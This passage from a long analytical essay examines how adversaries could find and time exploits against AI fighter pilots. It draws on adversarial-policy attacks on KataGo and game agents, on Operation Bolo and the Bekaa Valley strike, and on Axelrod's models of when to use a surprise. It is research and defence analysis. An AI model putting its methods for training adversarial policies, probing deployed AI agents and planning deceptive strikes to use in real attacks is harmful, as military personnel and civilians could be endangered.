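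The different network design was meant to test an explanation proposed by KataGo's developer. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses small neighbourhoods of the board and combines the results. Such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, a design that can compare distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, it played about as well as the top human players, but it was also vulnerable to the cyclic attack. Even the original attacker, which had never played against the new program, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits.

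With the convolutional design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since copies of KataGo may never seriously attack one another's large rings. AI pilots trained through self-play could have similar gaps.

In all these experiments, defending against any one known attack took little computing, while finding the attacks took much more. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as retraining KataGo. An AI pilot's owner could therefore fix a known exploit fairly quickly, but would have less reason to believe that the fix also stopped similar exploits. These results cover KataGo only up to May 2024, and later versions may be more resistant.

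### Opponents with only a few games

The KataGo attackers could play as many games as their computers allowed, while human players who meet a new program in public get only a few. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar program beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, 5–0 at StarCraft II, a game in which players build bases and armies and can see only the parts of the map near their own units. MaNa faced a different version of AlphaStar in each game, so finding a weakness in one might not have helped him against the next.

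In a live match in January 2019, MaNa beat another new version of AlphaStar, which had to move its view around the map as a human does. MaNa kept flying a transport with a couple of units into AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar pulled back its whole army each time, and MaNa used the delay to build a stronger one. MaNa found and exploited this repeated mistake within one game, without a copy of the program to practise on. But one win against a version with a new restriction doesn't show how often the trick would have worked.

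OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, gives a better idea of how often people find such weaknesses. After it beat the world champions in April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against it for a few days. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat it, winning 42 games between them. Some of these teams may have found a weakness, while others may simply have played well or been lucky. Such a low loss rate against thousands of determined players does not rule out a serious weakness, because KataGo also looked safe until someone trained a program to beat it.

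Trained attacks can also work in StarCraft, despite its hidden information. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* describes an adversarial policy that beat a StarCraft II program. The paper's authors believe this was the first practical attack of its kind on such a complicated video game.

To find flaws before outsiders did, AlphaStar's developers trained programs called exploiters alongside the main ones. The exploiters searched for strategies that beat the main programs, which then practised against those strategies. According to Mila's *Daniel Bairamian*, a page about a researcher at the Canadian AI institute, the pool of opponents in such systems also includes past versions of the main program, and the amount of computing required is a major drawback.

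An exploiter works much like the KataGo attackers, except that the owner runs it during training. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest that training with a varied group of opponents may protect better than self-play alone, but neither team tested this on Go. KataGo's retraining is a reason for caution, because it still lost to new attackers after nine rounds against successive ones. However, those attackers all used the same basic trick, and a good group of exploiters would use many different ones.

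### Air combat

No one is known to have published an adversarial policy trained against an air-combat agent. The comparison table by Pierron and Lahire covers 22 studies, none of which sets out to attack a trained agent. Air forces may have trained such a policy in secret. Outside researchers could do so fairly easily, since six of the 22 studies released their code.

An attack might also take little time to train. Pierron and Lahire note that Lockheed Martin's team needed nearly a month to train PHANG-MAN's low-level policies on a machine with 64 processors. An attack that took 3 to 14 per cent as long, as with the robots and KataGo, would need about one to four days on the same machine. Nobody has checked whether those proportions hold for air combat.

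Several groups have used similar methods to improve AI pilots, rather than to find ways to beat a particular one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Maneuver Strategy in Air Combat by Alternate Freeze Games*, trained two simulated aircraft by freezing each in turn while the other learned. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained teams of simulated aircraft in a league of opponents. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous UAV Maneuvering Decisions by Refining Opponent Strategies*, had a program estimate how its opponent made decisions and use that estimate while learning to fight.

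*A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) describes three generations of a simulated dogfighting policy, each trained against a pool of earlier ones. Later generations generally won more. But training against the whole pool can make a policy worse against one particular member, because it rewards a good overall record. An owner who adds many exploiters to the pool may face the same trade-off.

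Some evidence suggests that an air-combat policy's ranking also depends on its opponents. In tests by Pope and colleagues, PHANG-MAN's Conservative Shooter averaged 28 wins against aggressive opponents, while its Aggressive Shooter averaged 19. Both averaged 22 against defensive opponents. These differences are small compared with KataGo's collapse, and all the opponents were built to fight well.

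The KataGo attackers had a working copy of their target, but an enemy without a copy of the AI pilot would have to practise on a substitute. The trained attacker's poor results against Leela Zero suggest how much less effective an attack can be when the target makes decisions differently from the substitute. The enemy would also have to train in a flight simulator, which only approximates real flight, whereas a computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly.

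Hidden information also makes the enemy's job harder. Both Go players see the whole board, so the attacker always knew what KataGo was responding to. *Opponent strategy cognition of one-on-one BVR air combat* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists what a pilot can know about an opponent beyond visual range. The pilot can measure a tracked opponent's position, speed and heading, but can only infer whether the opponent has detected the pilot's aircraft. The pilot can't see the opponent's remaining missiles and decoys, its fuel or how well its equipment performs.

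Hu and colleagues tried to find an opponent's weak points despite these gaps. They sorted each moment of a simulated fight into one of 16 situations using four yes-or-no questions: whether the opponent had detected an aircraft, had a warning of an aircraft, had detected a missile, and had a warning of a missile. For each situation, they used recordings to estimate how the opponent's likelihood of taking each action changed with factors such as distance. They report that this explained the opponent's actions and weaknesses more fully than existing methods did.

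This approach is more modest than training an adversarial policy, but its results are easier for a person to read. For example, it might show that an AI pilot nearly always fires at a certain distance once it has detected an aircraft and has no missile warning, though it wouldn't by itself show how to use that habit to win. An analyst who has only radar tracks also has to guess the answers to some of the four questions, and a wrong guess would assign the recorded action to the wrong situation.

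The physical risks also limit which exploits a pilot could use. KataGo's attacker could fall far behind because only the final score counted, but a pilot who lets an AI pilot build up a winning position may be killed before the exploit works. The sumo results are consistent with this, since the adversary did worse when falling over meant losing. The most useful exploits in the air would probably be those that put the pilot in little danger if they fail, such as provoking the AI into firing missiles from far enough away that the pilot can escape them. An uncrewed aircraft could take bigger risks, especially if it were cheap.

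Finally, the AI pilot may change while the enemy is still training. KataGo's released versions stayed available, so the researchers could attack each one for as long as they liked. After KataGo's developers retrained it, adapting the cyclic attacker took another 1,155 processor days, or about 12 days on 100 processors. An enemy would face at least a similar delay after each update, plus the time needed to get a copy of the new policy. The Go results suggest that the enemy could save time by starting from its old attack, because the retrained versions usually lost to a variation of it.

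## Provoking a response and striking once: Operation Bolo and the Bekaa Valley

Unlike the researchers who attacked KataGo, an air force has to study most enemies in live encounters, where the enemy chooses whether to react and may notice the test. Two air battles show how this has worked against people. Over North Vietnam in 1967, American pilots already knew what conditions would make enemy fighters take off, and recreated them. Over Lebanon in 1982, Israel attacked Syrian missile batteries after studying their radars for months.

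### The habit behind Operation Bolo

In late 1966 American F-105 fighter-bombers began carrying the QRC-160, a pod that jammed the radars of North Vietnam's missiles and anti-aircraft guns. The North Vietnamese responded by sending up more fighters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MiG Sweep* (1998). Their best fighter was the MiG-21, of which the Americans thought North Vietnam had only 16. Ground controllers guided the MiGs in behind an F-105 formation, where the MiGs fired heat-seeking missiles and left. An attack could succeed even if every missile missed, because an F-105 pilot who dropped the bombs early in order to fight could no longer bomb the target. Antuña's *Operation BOLO Research Paper* reports that in December the MiG-21s shot down two F-105s and made a fifth of all strike sorties drop their bombs early.

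According to Vanderpool's *“OK, Wolf Pack, go get ‘em!” Operation BOLO*, the controllers avoided the F-4 Phantom, the main American fighter, by keeping the MiGs on the ground when F-4s were in the air. American rules forbade bombing the airfields, so the only way to destroy the MiGs was to get them to take off.

On radar, the controllers had to tell F-105s from F-4s by indirect signs. F-105s flew the same routes at the same speeds, their pilots used familiar call signs, and only they carried the jamming pod. The Americans had been losing aircraft because of this predictability. HistoryNet credits Captain John Stone, an F-4 pilot based in Thailand, with the idea of exploiting it by disguising F-4s as F-105s. Stone's commander, Colonel Robin Olds, turned the idea into a plan.

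Twelve flights of four F-4s would reach the airfields around Hanoi five minutes apart. A MiG could stay in the air for about 55 minutes, so if F-4s kept arriving and blocked the route to China, the MiGs would have to fight or run out of fuel. The first three flights could fire without identifying a target by eye, since any other aircraft in the area would be hostile. According to Kadena Air Base's summary of a book by the American air commander, General William Momyer, the date also took advantage of the Christmas and New Year pause, when MiGs had been especially active in the past.

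Accounts differ on how complete the disguise was. Vanderpool says the F-4s used F-105 call signs, and Olds said the same in a memoir. But Air & Space Forces Magazine says planners named the flights after cars, to Olds's dismay, and the Air Force's official history records "Ford" as one flight's call sign. If that is right, the trick worked even though the call signs didn't match the F-105s'. Nobody has established which cues the controllers relied on. An opponent trying to fool an AI pilot with false signals would face the same uncertainty if it had no working copy of the AI to test.

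### The ambush and what followed

On 2 January 1967 Olds's flight came in at 480 knots, sped up to 540 at the Red River and spread out into the formation that F-105s used with their pods. A solid layer of cloud hid the F-4s from observers on the ground. The flight reached Phuc Yen airfield on time and found no MiGs. Controllers had held the MiGs back for about 15 minutes, apparently because of the weather. Olds flew past and turned round. When a radar contact slipped underneath and into the cloud, Olds chose not to chase it, because an F-105 wouldn't have. Then MiG-21s began coming up through the cloud, just as the second flight of F-4s arrived.

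In about 13 minutes of fighting, 12 F-4s claimed seven MiG-21s without losing an aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 14 MiGs in the fight, while LeMay Center's *March Doctrine Paragon* (2025) says at least 11. Vanderpool adds two possible kills, but the North Vietnamese acknowledged only five losses, which was still nearly a third of the estimated MiG-21 fleet. The deception got the F-4s into position, but of the 30 missiles they fired, only 16 guided properly and seven brought down a MiG.

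Much of the plan never happened. The flights from Da Nang that were supposed to help trap the MiGs judged the weather too bad to join in, and the last four flights from Thailand arrived after the fight was over. Antuña criticises Olds for scheduling the American side in great detail while giving little thought to how long the enemy would take to react. Each flight could spend only about five minutes over the target, so if the enemy controllers had waited much longer, they might have avoided the ambush without recognising it.

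The Americans tried another version within days, according to the official history, *Aces and Aerial Victories* (Futrell, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 1976). MiGs had driven off lone weather-reconnaissance aircraft on 3 and 4 January. On 5 January two armed F-4s flew a similar route, close enough together to look like one aircraft on radar, but drew no response. The Americans repeated the flight on 6 January, met four MiGs and shot down two. An analyst who saw only the first flight might have concluded that the North Vietnamese had changed their behaviour.

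The North Vietnamese fell for two similar tricks in five days, which is a reason not to overestimate how fast people learn from a surprise. After that they mostly stayed out of combat. Futrell and colleagues describe a two-month lull, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a three-month stand-down, and LeMay Center describes four months of relief from air attack. Bad weather explains part of this. A shortage of aircraft probably doesn't explain the rest, since North Vietnam had more MiG-21s in crates. Its pilots trained during this time, and its commanders worked on new tactics. On 23 August 1967, North Vietnamese fighters attacked a large American force that included Olds and destroyed three aircraft without losing any of their own.

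The owner of an AI pilot could similarly ground its aircraft while developers retrained the policy. Retraining might take less time than the North Vietnamese needed, but the owner's airspace would be less well defended until the update was ready.

### Nine years between two wars

Israel's problem in 1982 was missiles rather than fighters. In the first three days of the October 1973 war, it had lost 50 aircraft, about one for every 24 sorties, largely because it had to support its army before it could deal with Egypt's and Syria's air defences. David Ivry, then second in command of the Israeli Air Force, concluded that the air force had to find a way to counter the missile batteries. *The Bekaa Valley War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002) relies heavily on Ivry, who commanded the air force by 1982. It is well informed about Israeli decisions but describes Syrian intentions mostly as Ivry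 understood them.

Syria began moving missile batteries into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in April 1981. The missiles needed radar to find and follow their targets, and Israel could record every transmission. Weapons and Warfare describes months of drone flights that made the Syrians switch on their radars, so that the Israelis could locate the batteries and collect the data needed to jam them. That account gives the wrong month for the 1982 strike, so its details may be unreliable, but Air & Space Forces Magazine also reports that drones tested the batteries' radar and radio frequencies before the war. Israeli crews meanwhile practised for months against dummy batteries in the Negev desert.

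Listening and jamming conflicted. Ivry explained that a force can jam a signal to help its fighters, but not when it wants to hear what the enemy is sending. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-85*, a manual on operations that use radio, radar and similar signals, calls an enemy frequency "guarded" when it is yielding useful information. A commander should jam such a frequency only after weighing the gain against the information lost.

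The Israelis also had to keep their intelligence up to date. They had planned to attack 14 batteries, but on 8 June drones saw five more moving into the valley from the Golan Heights. Ivry changed the plan the next morning, and drones tracked all 19 until the attack. The radar recordings were still useful because the Syrians could move a battery overnight much more easily than they could redesign it.

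### The strike of 9 June

The strike force set out at 2 p.m. Syria ordered its patrolling fighters to land, which Ivry took to mean that the missile crews wanted to be free to fire at anything in the air. Drones went in first, and the Syrians switched on their radars to deal with them. Weapons and Warfare adds that Syrian operators reported large formations of unidentified aircraft at many places over Lebanon. Israeli F-4s then fired missiles that home in on radar signals. Ivry held back the laser-guided bombs at first because they took longer to use, which would have kept aircraft near the batteries for longer.

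A battery that left its radar off would have been harder to find, but it couldn't have defended anything. Once it switched the radar on, it became a target. Crews who suspected that the first aircraft were drones still faced this choice, because a real attack might be right behind them.

Syrian fighters took off about 20 minutes into the attack. Jamming cut them off from the controllers who normally directed them. Ivry sent Israeli fighters against them four at a time, in fights that lasted a minute or two. He recalled that the Israelis shot down about 26 MiGs within half an hour. He also thought the Syrian pilots lost confidence as their losses grew, which made them easier to beat.

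According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Israel destroyed all 19 batteries within two hours without losing an aircraft. In other accounts, it destroyed 17 that afternoon and the rest the following day. The magazine puts Syrian aircraft losses by the ceasefire on 11 June at 82 in its text and 87 in a heading. It reports no Israeli losses in air combat, which Ivry put down mainly to luck, given how many aircraft were crowded into a small area. About two weeks later, a Syrian missile shot down an Israeli F-4 loitering near a newly arrived battery, so Israel had not learned everything about how Syria might use its missiles.

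An AI pilot would have clear advantages over the Syrian pilots. It carries its policy on board, so it could keep fighting if jamming cut off its controllers, and a string of losses wouldn't demoralize it. But being unaffected by losses could also be a weakness, because a frozen policy may keep attacking when a human pilot who has just heard three others shot down might reasonably turn back.

### What to hide until war

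Air forces expect others to probe them. JP 3-85 defines electromagnetic probing as transmitting into an adversary's devices or systems to learn how they work and what they can do. It also suggests that partly disrupting an enemy's system may be the best way to find out how the enemy responds.

One answer is a reserve mode, a way of operating kept hidden in peacetime so that an enemy can't prepare for it. A radar might use one set of frequencies and pulse patterns day to day and save another for war. The US military calls these "wartime reserve modes", and its definition in JP 3-85 also covers communications, navigation aids, weapons, countermeasures and the procedures for using them. All of these help if the enemy doesn't know or understand them before their first use, but an enemy who knew them in advance could exploit or neutralise them.

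However, people have to be able to use the mode the first time it matters. Operators need to know what their screens will look like, technicians need to know that the equipment works, and friendly forces need to recognise the new signals as friendly. Practising in the open would reveal the mode. Crews can use simulators or send the signals through cables instead of an antenna, but neither fully reproduces a sky crowded with other transmissions. Even ordinary jamming is hard to practise. Breaking Defense reports that in US exercises a 1,000-watt jammer may run at only 50 watts to avoid disturbing civilian signals, and that jamming may be allowed for as little as ten minutes in an exercise lasting several days.

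Little public evidence shows how well reserve modes have worked in war, but Operation Bolo shows what can go wrong with equipment that crews haven't practised with. The F-105s' pods reached the F-4 squadrons only the night before, and nobody had tested how they would look on enemy radar when an F-4 carried them. The pod replaced a fuel tank under one wing, so the F-4s had to carry a tank under the belly. When Olds dropped that tank, it tore a hole about four feet across in the aircraft. Olds got home, but a similar fault in a radar or missile could decide a fight.

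For an AI pilot, the reserve mode could be a second policy, or the usual policy with different limits on how close it may fly or when it may fire. Developers could train and test it in simulation without transmitting anything. The shelved models in RAND's experiment were replacements for a stolen one, but a reserve policy would be useful even without a theft, because an enemy that had spent years watching the ordinary policy would not have seen the reserve one.

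However, a policy that has flown only in simulation may have faults that would quickly show up in a real aircraft. Human pilots flying alongside it would also have to get used to a teammate that suddenly behaves differently. The owner could test the policy over remote ranges or in a few short flights, at some risk of being watched. The owner might do better to hold back a small change that engineers can test thoroughly than a whole new way of fighting.

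### Would an AI pilot give itself away?

Probing an AI pilot might look much like incidents that already happen near borders. An aircraft could approach a patrol, lock on with its radar, turn away and record what the AI pilot did. It could then repeat the approach from another height or with its radar off.

A frozen policy is in one respect ideal for repeated probing, because it doesn't get tired or bored and can't remember last week's intruder unless its developers have given it a way to. A human pilot who meets the same feint for the fifth time may become suspicious. Yet the North Vietnamese were still deceived on 6 January, as were the Syrian radar crews after months of drone flights. People following a procedure can be nearly as predictable as a program, especially when ignoring a real attack would be worse than reacting to a false one.

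Even a frozen policy could also respond differently to the same feint. The AI pilot might turn away because it is short of fuel, which the intruder can't see. Some policies use a memory of the last few seconds or minutes, so a third feint in one flight may get a different response from the first. A probe also tests the whole organisation, including its commanders and controllers. They were the ones who decided to keep the MiGs around Hanoi on the ground and to land the Syrian fighters. Humans will probably make such decisions for AI aircraft too, and they can become suspicious even if the policy can't.

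Some probing may not require an encounter. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries can learn from the publicly released AI models on which American military systems depend. This seems a bigger risk for planning software built on such models than for an AI pilot trained in a closed simulator, because the pilot has no public version to probe.

The owner could also give misleading responses on purpose. Suppose the AI pilot's wartime policy is to turn away from a threat at 35 kilometres. In peacetime, engineers could add a rule that makes the aircraft turn at 50. An enemy that planned an ambush around the larger figure would be wrong by 15 kilometres, or 25 seconds if the aircraft were closing at 600 metres per second. Adding such a rule is easier than teaching a squadron of pilots to fly a false habit convincingly and then drop it when war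 begins.

Antuña's main lesson from Bolo is that it is easier to deceive people by confirming what they already expect than by changing their minds. A false habit would therefore work best if it looked like an ordinary consequence of the AI pilot's training. It would also have to appear in exercises and test flights, or an enemy comparing recordings might notice the difference. The greatest danger is that a real attack could begin while the peacetime rule was still switched on. Letting the AI pilot decide which approaches are only probes wouldn't solve this, because a good probe looks like an attack until the intruder turns away.

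A careful enemy would want to check that the AI pilot still behaved as expected shortly before striking, much as Israel's drones tracked the batteries on the morning of 9 June. But that check might alert the owner. The owner, in turn, can disguise only the habits it knows about. KataGo's developers couldn't have hidden its weakness involving large rings of stones, because they didn't know about it.

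## When to use an exploit that may work only once

An air force that has found what looks like an exploit in an enemy's AI pilot can use it now, save it for a more important day, or test it once more. Using it may show the enemy what to fix. If the air force saves it, an ordinary software update may remove it before then. Another test would add evidence that the exploit works but may alert the enemy.

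### What ten observations are worth

In an invented example, an analyst has seen an AI pilot face the same feint ten times, and every time it fired too early. The analyst wants to know how low the true rate of this mistake, p, could plausibly be. If the observations are independent, the chance of seeing the mistake ten times out of ten is p¹⁰. The usual lower bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

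p¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

The analyst can say with 95 per cent confidence that the AI pilot makes the mistake at least 74 per cent of the time. But the owner may have updated the policy since the last observation. If the analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an update has removed the mistake, the cautious estimate of the exploit's chance of working falls to 0.74 × 0.70, or 52 per cent.

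An eleventh successful rehearsal would raise the bound to 76 per cent. But if the owner might notice it, and the chance of an update therefore rose to 50 per cent, the estimate would fall to 38 per cent. The rehearsal would be worth making only if it raised the chance of an update to no more than about 32 per cent.

Early observations add much more than later ones. A single success gives a lower bound of 5 per cent, so Banger's one longer fight against Falco was weak evidence. It takes 29 successes without a failure to raise that bound to 90 per cent, and 59 to raise it to 95. If there is a 30 per cent chance of an update, even 59 successes give an estimate of 67 per cent. The analyst could get the same estimate from the original ten observations by establishing that the chance of an update was 10 per cent. Finding out which software version is flying may therefore be more useful than watching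 the same habit again.

The example leaves out the best reason to rehearse, which is that a failure might lead the attacker to call off an expensive operation. If the AI pilot ignored the eleventh feint, the bound would drop to 64 per cent. An attacker who would strike regardless of the result gains only practice from rehearsing.

Several of the assumptions are also doubtful. Ten approaches in one afternoon, against the same aircraft in the same weather, are hardly independent. If the AI pilot's policy is fixed and has no randomness, the analyst may learn no more from ten identical passes than from one. Varying the height, speed and distance would provide more information.

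Choosing the habit after looking at the recordings can also make it seem more reliable than it is. Suppose the analyst checks 20 habits, each of which really appears 74 per cent of the time. On average, about one of them will show up in all ten recordings by luck, and it will look like the best exploit. The analyst can avoid this by picking the habit first and then counting only new observations, but this is risky when each one might alert the owner.

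The 30 per cent is a guess, so multiplying it by a statistical bound gives a rough planning figure, not a new 95 per cent bound. The multiplication also assumes that an update either removes the mistake completely or leaves it unchanged. That may be too pessimistic, because KataGo's retrained versions usually lost to a variation of the old attack. But the estimate is too optimistic in leaving out whether the attacker can take advantage of the AI pilot's mistake. In Operation Bolo, most of the Americans' missiles failed even though the deception worked.

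### One flaw in a hundred aircraft

Suppose an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of beating each of 100 aircraft with an exploit. The expected number beaten is 60, whether the aircraft fail independently or all together. The spread around 60 is very different. With independent failures, the standard deviation is

√(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 5

so the attacker will nearly always beat between 50 and 70. If a shared policy means that the exploit works on every aircraft or on none, the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of beating all 100 and a 40 per cent chance of beating none. The standard deviation is then 49.

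Whether an attacker should prefer independent or identical failures depends on how many aircraft it needs to beat. If it needs to beat 50, independent failures give it a 98 per cent chance of success and identical failures 60 per cent. If it needs to beat 80, independent failures give it almost no chance, while identical failures still give it 60 per cent. A weaker air force that can win only by removing most of an enemy's fleet on the first day might reasonably gamble on identical failures, but a stronger one that expects to win anyway has less reason to plan around them.

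Real aircraft would fall in between, because copies of a policy act alike only when they receive similar inputs. Even weak correlation matters in a large fleet. If the correlation between any two aircraft's failures is only 0.2, the standard deviation is about 22.

Identical failures also make the first encounter very informative. An attacker can try the exploit on one aircraft and, if it works, use it on the others before the owner can update them. If it fails, the attacker has risked only one fight. An exploit that "works only once" could therefore work on many aircraft, provided that the attacker reaches them within hours or days. The first fight still alerts the owner, so the rest of the attacking force has to be close behind, as Israel's was in the Bekaa Valley.

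### Saving a surprise for a bigger occasion

Using an exploit to achieve surprise risks revealing it, as does using a double agent or a broken code. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked when a government should take that risk and when it should save the resource for a more important event. In Axelrod's model, the best rule is to save the resource until the stakes first reach a certain threshold, then use it.

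Axelrod illustrates this with a dice game in which the player can collect only once and must pay to keep waiting. The published results fit a game that costs $3.50 a roll on average and pays $3 for each spot on the roll the player accepts. Accepting the first roll is worth $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better is worth $8.25, more than any other rule. Waiting for a six loses $3, because the player needs six rolls on average, costing $21, to collect $18.

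The stakes matter only if the resource can affect them. Axelrod notes that a surprise involving tanks is worth little when the fighting is mostly in the air, however important the battle. An exploit against AI pilots would likewise be of little use in a campaign where they played a minor part.

A high threshold also means accepting losses that the resource could have prevented. One author claimed that Britain let German bombers destroy much of Coventry in 1940 to avoid revealing that it was reading German codes, though Axelrod cites two historians who dispute this. Whether or not the claim is true, a commander saving an exploit may have to let pilots fight without it, perhaps without telling them that it exists.

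Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to computer attacks. They describe an attacker's resource by two probabilities. *Stealth*, S, is the chance that it will still work next time if the attacker uses it now. *Persistence*, P, is the chance that it will still work next time if the attacker doesn't. Its value, V, is

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

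Here s is the present stakes and T the threshold, so Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that the attacker acts. G(T) is the average gain from acting, and w is a discount for having to wait until the next period. The first half covers using the resource: the attacker gains G(T) now and may be able to use it again. The second half covers holding back, which gains nothing now but leaves a better chance of having the resource later. Solving for V gives

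V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev work this out for stakes set by the roll of a die, with w at 0.9 and stealth at half of persistence:

| Persistence | Best threshold | Value of the resource |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Any roll | 3.66 |
| 60% | 2 or more | 4.87 |
| 80% | 3 or more | 5.77 |
| 100% | 4 or more | 7.69 |

A resource that will probably be gone tomorrow is worth using today, even for a small gain. Greater stealth also favours using a resource sooner. With persistence fixed at 80 per cent, an attacker with 10 per cent stealth should wait for a roll of three or more. If stealth is also 80 per cent, the attacker should act on every roll, because using the resource doesn't make losing it any more likely.

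Waiting is more attractive when stakes are occasionally enormous. If the die's six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, the lowest roll that justifies using the exploit rises from a three to a four, at 80 per cent persistence and 40 per cent stealth. War is probably closer to this uneven die, because a few battles matter far more than the rest.

### The cases behind the model

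Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, relied on four flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Axelrod and Iliev infer that Stuxnet's persistence was low, because repairing any one flaw might have disabled it. If each flaw independently had a 90 per cent chance of lasting a year, the chance of all four lasting would have been only 66 per cent. An exploit against an AI pilot would be fragile in the same way if it depended on a particular sensor, safety rule and version of the policy.

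Stuxnet's designers also made it stealthy. It damaged centrifuges in short bursts, hid the changes from the control panel and escaped detection for 17 months. An exploit against an AI pilot might similarly survive many uses if each result looked like bad luck, such as a target escaping a missile.

Axelrod and Iliev give China's halt to rare earth exports in 2010 as an example of bad timing. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare earths that year, and manufacturers need them for electronics and cars. After Japan detained a Chinese trawler captain, China abruptly stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China could have kept its hold on the market for years and should have saved the threat for a more important dispute.

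These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. Axelrod and Iliev estimated stealth and persistence after the events, and adjusting those two estimates can make the model fit most decisions. The two researchers suggest, for example, that China's routine computer espionage makes sense if China expected its methods to go out of date soon, or if it expected some victims not to notice. The timing alone can't show which explanation is right.

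They also acknowledge that attackers will find the quantities hard to estimate, and that the model leaves out how the two sides respond to each other. This second omission is serious for air combat because the owner can choose when to update the AI pilot, what to reveal and whether to set a trap.

### A policy that changes every month

Persistence can be very high for ordinary software. Axelrod and Iliev cite research on the Chrome and Firefox browsers in which others independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of known flaws over three years. But an AI pilot's owner might remove an exploit without discovering it, by retraining the policy for some other reason.

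Suppose the owner updates the policy every month, and each update has a 30 per cent chance of removing a given exploit. The exploit then has a 0.7¹² chance of lasting a year, or a little over 1 per cent. It might seem to follow that the attacker should use it at once. Whether that is right depends on how often good opportunities come. The following results use the same formula and an ordinary die, with no discount for waiting, and assume that the attacker always loses the exploit after using it:

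| Opportunities | Chance of lasting until the next one | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 1% | Any roll |
| One a month | 70% | 3 or more |
| Ten a month | 96% | 5 or more |

In peacetime, an attacker may meet the AI pilot in a useful situation only once or twice a year, and it has little reason to save an exploit that one of the frequent updates could remove. In a war with fighting every few days, the attacker can wait for a better opportunity because it will have many before the next update. If it knew the date of that update, it would settle for less valuable opportunities as the date approached.

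Axelrod noticed in 1979 that a government has an incentive to use a resource in peacetime when the risk of losing it builds up each year and important events are rare. It might do so to influence what the other side spends on defence, for instance. If a government used an exploit to make a rival's AI pilots perform badly in a border encounter, the rival might ground them or delay buying more, even if nobody was hurt.

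An owner's search for flaws in its own AI pilot has a similar effect. Axelrod and Iliev reason that when more people look for software flaws, each flaw is likely to remain usable for less time, so anyone who holds one should use it sooner. Thorough testing by the owner would thus shorten the life of an enemy's exploits, but might also prompt the enemy to use them earlier. The owner would probably still benefit, because the enemy would be more likely to use an exploit when less is at stake.

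Defenders may not fix a flaw as soon as they find it, though. In a study that Axelrod and Iliev cite, companies had not repaired about 30 per cent of publicly known flaws a month after their release. An attacker whose exploit has been noticed may therefore still have some time to use it, and the stealth in the formula should include that time.

Axelrod and Iliev also warn owners not to judge how vulnerable they are by what happens when little is at stake, because an attacker may be saving an exploit for higher stakes. A fleet that has flown hundreds of uneventful patrols could still have a serious flaw that an enemy considers too valuable to use on a patrol.

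### When the habit is bait

The owner may also be planning a surprise, such as a false habit added to its AI pilot or a reserve policy kept for war. If it follows Axelrod's reasoning, it will save these for the most important battles, so the AI pilot's ordinary behaviour will be least reliable as a guide when the attacker most wants to depend on it. Axelrod warns that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents when the stakes are large. The sociologist Erving Goffman had written that perhaps nothing should be trusted when the stakes are high enough, and Axelrod replied that something has to be trusted.

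Rock-paper-scissors shows the risk of trusting a pattern. Suppose a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and an opponent has been playing rock 60 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 20 per cent each. Always playing paper against that pattern scores an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 a game. But if the pattern was bait, the opponent can switch to scissors, and a player who keeps choosing paper will lose every game.

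A player can avoid this by choosing each move a third of the time. This is the game's equilibrium strategy, and nobody can beat it on average, but it gains nothing from an opponent who plays too much rock. A simple compromise is to play paper a quarter of the time and follow the equilibrium otherwise. This gains 0.1 if the pattern is real and loses at most 0.25 if it isn't.

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) offers a better compromise, called a restricted Nash response. It is the player's solution to an altered game in which the opponent follows the observed pattern with probability p and otherwise does whatever hurts the player most. When p is 0, the solution is the original game's equilibrium, and when p is 1, the player trusts the pattern completely. In between, the solution gains as much as possible from the pattern for the amount it risks losing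 to an opponent who departs from it.

| Strategy | Rock / paper / scissors | Gain if the pattern is real | Largest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0 | 0 |
| Simple compromise | 25% / 50% / 25% | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Restricted Nash response | 33% / 58% / 8% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Always paper | 0% / 100% / 0% | 0.4 | 1 |

The table shows the restricted response for a p of five-ninths. It gains twice as much as the simple compromise for the same risk, mainly because it almost never plays scissors, which loses to the rock that the opponent seems to favour. The simple compromise still plays scissors a quarter of the time as a precaution, but this makes it no safer.

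The right choice also depends on how likely the bait is. Of these four strategies, always playing paper earns the most on average if the chance of bait is below about 21 per cent. Between 21 and 44 per cent, the restricted response does best, and above that, ignoring the pattern does best.

An attacker with a single chance can't use these averages directly. Someone who plays the restricted response once still has to show one hand, and may lose the full 1. In the air, the attacker can limit its loss by sending only a few aircraft at first, or by arming them for an ordinary fight in case the AI pilot doesn't make the expected mistake. Either precaution probably makes the exploit less damaging when it works.

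### A new version of an old opponent

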